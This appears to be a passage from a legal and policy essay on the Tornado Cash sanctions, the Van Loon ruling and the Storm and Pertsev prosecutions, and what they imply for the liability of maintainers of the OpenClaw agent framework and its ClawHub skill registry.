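On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which had previously named countries, organisations and people. In its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was probably close to the total that had ever passed through the mixer, including lawful money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cited an estimate that 23% of the money sent to mixers in 2022 came from addresses with known links to crime.

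Americans could no longer make any transaction involving Tornado Cash's property, and anyone who deliberately breaches sanctions can go to prison. But the listing did not make clear whether "Tornado Cash" meant the source code, the website, the programs on the blockchain or the people involved. As a precaution, GitHub removed the code and suspended the main developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, then posted a copy on GitHub with EFF's support.

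Five weeks after the sanctions, the Treasury explained that Americans could copy, publish, discuss and teach the code as long as they did not use it for forbidden transactions. GitHub put the code back in "read-only" mode, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*. People could study it there but not work on it together. EFF (2023) complained that the guidance still left unclear whether developers could improve the code or reuse it in another mixer.

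Tornado Cash's main website also went offline, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions with its pools, and Ethermine, which processed Ethereum transactions at the time, stopped handling Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals. Some of the services that pass finished blocks of transactions to the network filtered out sanctioned addresses, sometimes after a delay. Flashbots, one of these services, took two days to update its list after the Treasury added addresses on 8 November 2022, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023).

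These measures did not fully stop Tornado Cash transactions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined the 12 largest block builders, the businesses that choose which transactions go into each block. Together they built about 79% of all blocks. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. After a court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, some large builders began to leave these transactions out. Two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them, so a system designed to resist censorship depended heavily on two businesses.

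### How far use fell

Ethereum's records are public, so researchers could count every deposit, which nobody can do for OpenClaw installations. Brownworth and colleagues compared weekly averages before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307, withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341, and total transactions fell by 72%. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found a drop of about 83% in daily deposits by 1 October 2022. Even so, 487 addresses had deposited ether worth about $63 million since the day after the announcement.

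*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) tracked Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025 and reported a fall of more than 90% on all three within a month. The New York study's 72% is the safer figure, because the paper's deposit counts for Ethereum are inconsistent. It gives an average of over 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, which implies more than 500,000 in that period, but its own table lists only about 202,000 for the whole five and a half years. The 90% figure may have been measured from a peak.

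The two studies also disagree about the money in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that three of the four Ethereum pools came to hold more than before the sanctions, so the remaining users still had plenty of deposits to hide among. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools together lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The fourth pool, for deposits of 100 ether, explains part of the difference, because it held most of the money and was the one that Brownworth and colleagues did not find had grown. It doesn't explain all of it, because they also saw the total value recover in 2023.

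Both studies found that far fewer people used the mixer. The sanctions are the likely cause, since the number of users fell sharply in the week of the announcement. But neither study had a similar, unsanctioned mixer to compare it with, and Cristodaro and colleagues note that they could not see whether people had moved to other ways of hiding money.

Criminals still use Tornado Cash. In November 2026, a thief who had stolen $270 million in cryptocurrency began moving tens of millions of dollars through it, according to *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026). Someone who has already stolen that much has little reason to fear violating sanctions, so sanctions are more likely to deter people who only want to keep a donation private and have a great deal to lose.

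### Why unchangeable code was not property

Six users sued the Treasury. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. The six lost in a Texas trial court but won on 26 November 2024 in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

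*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) depended on whether Tornado Cash's pools were "property". A 1977 law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Judge Willett wrote that property is something a person can own, and that owners can normally keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the pools, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

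The Treasury argued that its own definition of property included contracts and services "of any nature". The trial court had agreed and compared a pool to a vending machine, which is an open offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, and that a contract needs two parties, while a user of the pools dealt only with software. He considered the pools a tool that people could use to provide a service, rather than a service themselves, because a service involves human effort.

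The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash made money from the pools. But the fees came from the relayer registry, which people could still change, and went to holders who had locked up the project's token, TORN, to take part in its governance. The Treasury had not shown that any foreigner had collected these fees.

The ruling covers only the programs that nobody can change. It did not decide whether the Treasury could block the registry, or whether Tornado Cash was an organisation. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) calls the difference between changeable and unchangeable programs a critical technical distinction. That difference gives developers who fear sanctions a reason to give up control of their code, even if they could have used that control to keep criminals out.

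The Treasury told the trial court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025). Its explanation, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, referred to "novel legal and policy issues" and did not admit a mistake. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Treasury then argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the users still wanted a judgment. The trial court gave them one in April, declaring the sanctions unlawful.

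The Treasury had gone further than the appeal ruling required by also delisting the website. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* noted that the Treasury did not delist Roman Semenov, one of the developers. Sanctioning a named foreigner does not raise the question of whether anyone owns a program. Use of the mixer had not recovered by June 2025 in the data of Cristodaro and colleagues, although their abstract mentions a limited rebound, and three months after the delisting is early to judge.

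### Roman Storm in New York

In August 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Semenov and another developer, Roman Storm, with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm, who lived in the United States, stood trial without Semenov in July 2025.

Prosecutors presented Tornado Cash as a business. Storm and his partners ran the website most people used to reach the pools, set up the relayer system and held TORN tokens, whose value could rise as more people used the mixer. They also knew about the thefts. In spring 2022 they made the website block addresses on the sanctions list, but a thief could get around this by first moving the money to a new address. The defence replied that Storm could not control the pools, had never held anyone's money and had no agreement with the hackers.

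On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two charges. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the part of the conspiracy charge about failing to register with the government. They relied instead on a provision about transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime, so knowledge was central to the case and the conviction did not rest on a missing licence alone.

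Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction. In March 2026, while he was still contesting it, prosecutors asked to try him again on the two undecided charges.

### Alexey Pertsev in the Netherlands

Dutch police arrested a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the American sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

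Pertsev argued that the pools ran by themselves and that he could not stop criminals from using them. The court answered that the mixer worked exactly as he and his partners had designed it. They had chosen to combine strong anonymity with almost no means of detecting stolen money, and had then made that choice permanent. In the court's view, they could not escape responsibility by giving up control. Six months later the Fifth Circuit reached nearly the opposite result, but it was deciding a different question, which was whether the program was anyone's property. A program's developers can be guilty of a crime even if nobody owns the program.

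Dutch law also made a conviction easier. Prosecutors had to prove only that Pertsev knew there was a considerable chance that criminals would use the mixer and accepted that chance, not that he wanted them to use it. He appealed, and in February 2025 he left detention with an electronic tag to prepare his case.

### What the convictions had in common

Other American cases help separate writing code from what the defendants did with it. The last case in the table may be the most relevant to agents, though it does not involve cryptocurrency. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. Such programs have lawful uses, but he offered his on a forum popular with hackers.

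| Defendant | Activity beyond writing code | Money | Knowledge of crimes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Running the website and setting up the relayers | TORN tokens | Part of the charge that led to conviction | Guilty on one charge, no verdict on two |
| Pertsev | Work on the same project | TORN tokens | Acceptance of a considerable risk | Five years and four months, under appeal in early 2025 |
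| The two developers of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer | Running the server that coordinated the mixing | Fees | Admitted in guilty pleas | Five years and four years |
| Roman Sterlingov, operator of Bitcoin Fog | Running a mixer that took customers' coins | Fees | Part of the money laundering charges | Twelve and a half years |
| Huddleston | Selling the program to hackers | Sales | Admitted in a guilty plea | Two years and nine months |

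A federal appeals court has since upheld Sterlingov's conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. His defence focused on whether he operated Bitcoin Fog, so the case gives little guidance on whether people who write software are liable.

None of these people went to prison just for posting code. Each also ran a service, sold a product or stood to gain from its use, and each prosecution relied on what the defendant knew. Pertsev comes closest to an exception, because the Dutch court held him responsible for programs he could no longer change.

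### The position of an agent's maintainer

The charge that led to Storm's conviction would not apply to OpenClaw, which does not transmit money for its users. A prosecutor would more likely accuse a maintainer of helping somebody break into computers. Under American law, the prosecutor would normally have to prove that the maintainer meant to help. Knowing that some users of a generally available product will misuse it is not enough. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in two civil cases, rejecting claims against Twitter in 2023 over terrorists who used its service and against American gun makers in 2025 over weapons that reached Mexican cartels.

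Someone who only posts an agent framework on GitHub therefore faces little legal risk in the United States. This should hold even if hijacked agents are widely reported, as long as the author has not designed the program for crime or advertised it to criminals. Someone who writes a skill that steals passwords faces much more risk. They may be charged with helping a thief, and a 2013 EU directive also requires member states to criminalise the intentional supply of programs designed mainly for hacking.

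Running a registry complicates the maintainer's position. Suppose a researcher tells the OpenClaw foundation that a skill on ClawHub is sending users' passwords to a stranger. The foundation can easily delete the skill, so it cannot say, as Storm did about the pools, that it has no control. If it deletes the skill the next day, nobody is likely to accuse it of a crime. But if it ignores repeated reports for three months while taking a share of the skill's sales, a prosecutor could argue that it had become a partner in the theft. That argument would be harder to make if the foundation was only slow and earned nothing from the skill.

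ClawHub's reporting button and automatic scans would help the foundation. Storm's weak address filter did not prevent his conviction, so a court might also ask whether the scans work and whether the maintainers believed they did.

A company that hosts agents for customers has the most control. It takes their payments, can see unusual traffic and can shut down a server. If the police tell the company that a customer's agent is breaking into hospitals and the company keeps renting that customer the server, it is much closer to the operator of Bitcoin Fog than to somebody who published code.

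Maintainers in Europe have more reason to worry about vague warnings. Austria, where Steinberger published OpenClaw, also treats knowingly accepting a serious risk as a form of intent for many crimes. An Austrian court would not have to follow the Dutch court, and it would probably see an important difference between OpenClaw, which ordinarily runs errands for its owner, and Tornado Cash, whose whole purpose was to hide the origin of money.

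### Could an authority sanction an agent?

The American sanctions law fits OpenClaw itself poorly, since it requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. It would suit a fork maintained by a foreign hacking group. The *Van Loon* ruling would not protect such a fork for long, because agent software is less independent than the mixer's pools. The fork would have a name, a website, a place to publish updates and perhaps a bank account, all of which people can own. But a copy already on a user's laptop would keep working, as the pools did.

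Sanctions on people can also affect a project. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions rules. If the Treasury sanctioned the maintainer of an agent framework, GitHub would probably close the maintainer's account, and American companies would stop paying the maintainer or working with them. Users could lose the one person who knew how to fix the software.

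Sanctions on agent software would probably reduce its use less than they did for Tornado Cash. A mixer gets worse for everyone when people leave, because fewer deposits remain to hide among. An agent sorts email equally well however many people use it. Sanctions would still deter banks and large companies, but these are the users most likely to run the software carefully.

### Responsibility for known misuse

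The best reason to hold developers responsible is that they are sometimes the only people who can easily prevent a harm. Storm and his partners could have used their website to ask users more questions about large deposits, an option the victims of the thefts did not have. It also seems wrong that someone can build a dangerous service, earn money from it and then avoid all responsibility by giving up the key that controls it.

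Everybody who maintains a popular program knows that some people misuse it. If that general knowledge were enough for a conviction, developers of web browsers and email programs would be at risk too. EFF argues that contributors should not answer for later crimes merely because they supplied code, since free software depends on many people improving it. Unpaid volunteers can avoid the risk by leaving. Others might stop reading abuse reports so that nobody could prove what they knew, which would particularly harm an agent framework whose maintainers need those reports to find flaws.

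American policy has moved towards protecting developers, though mostly those who work on cryptocurrency. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users did or for unwitting breaches of regulations. In August, two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He added that the department would not bring new charges under the provision used against Storm if the software was truly decentralised, did no more than automate transactions between users and gave its developer no control over users' money. The department can change this policy at any time. Its request for a second trial of Storm was consistent with the policy because it concerned money laundering and sanctions.

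A law would be more reliable. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 as part of a larger cryptocurrency markets bill, would keep developers who cannot control other people's money from counting as money transmitters. A separate bipartisan proposal in 2026 would limit the criminal provision in a similar way. Neither would help the maintainer of an agent framework, whose problem concerns access to computers and accounts, not money transfers.

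A similar law for agents would need a test other than control. Control is a sensible test for money because someone who never holds a customer's coins cannot steal them. Applied to agents, it would encourage maintainers to give up control, and they could then no longer publish security fixes. A better law would protect people who publish and repair code, and reserve criminal charges for those who intend to help criminals or who keep providing a service to a particular criminal after a specific and credible report. The foundation could then read every complaint about ClawHub without fear of prosecution, provided it acted on the serious ones.
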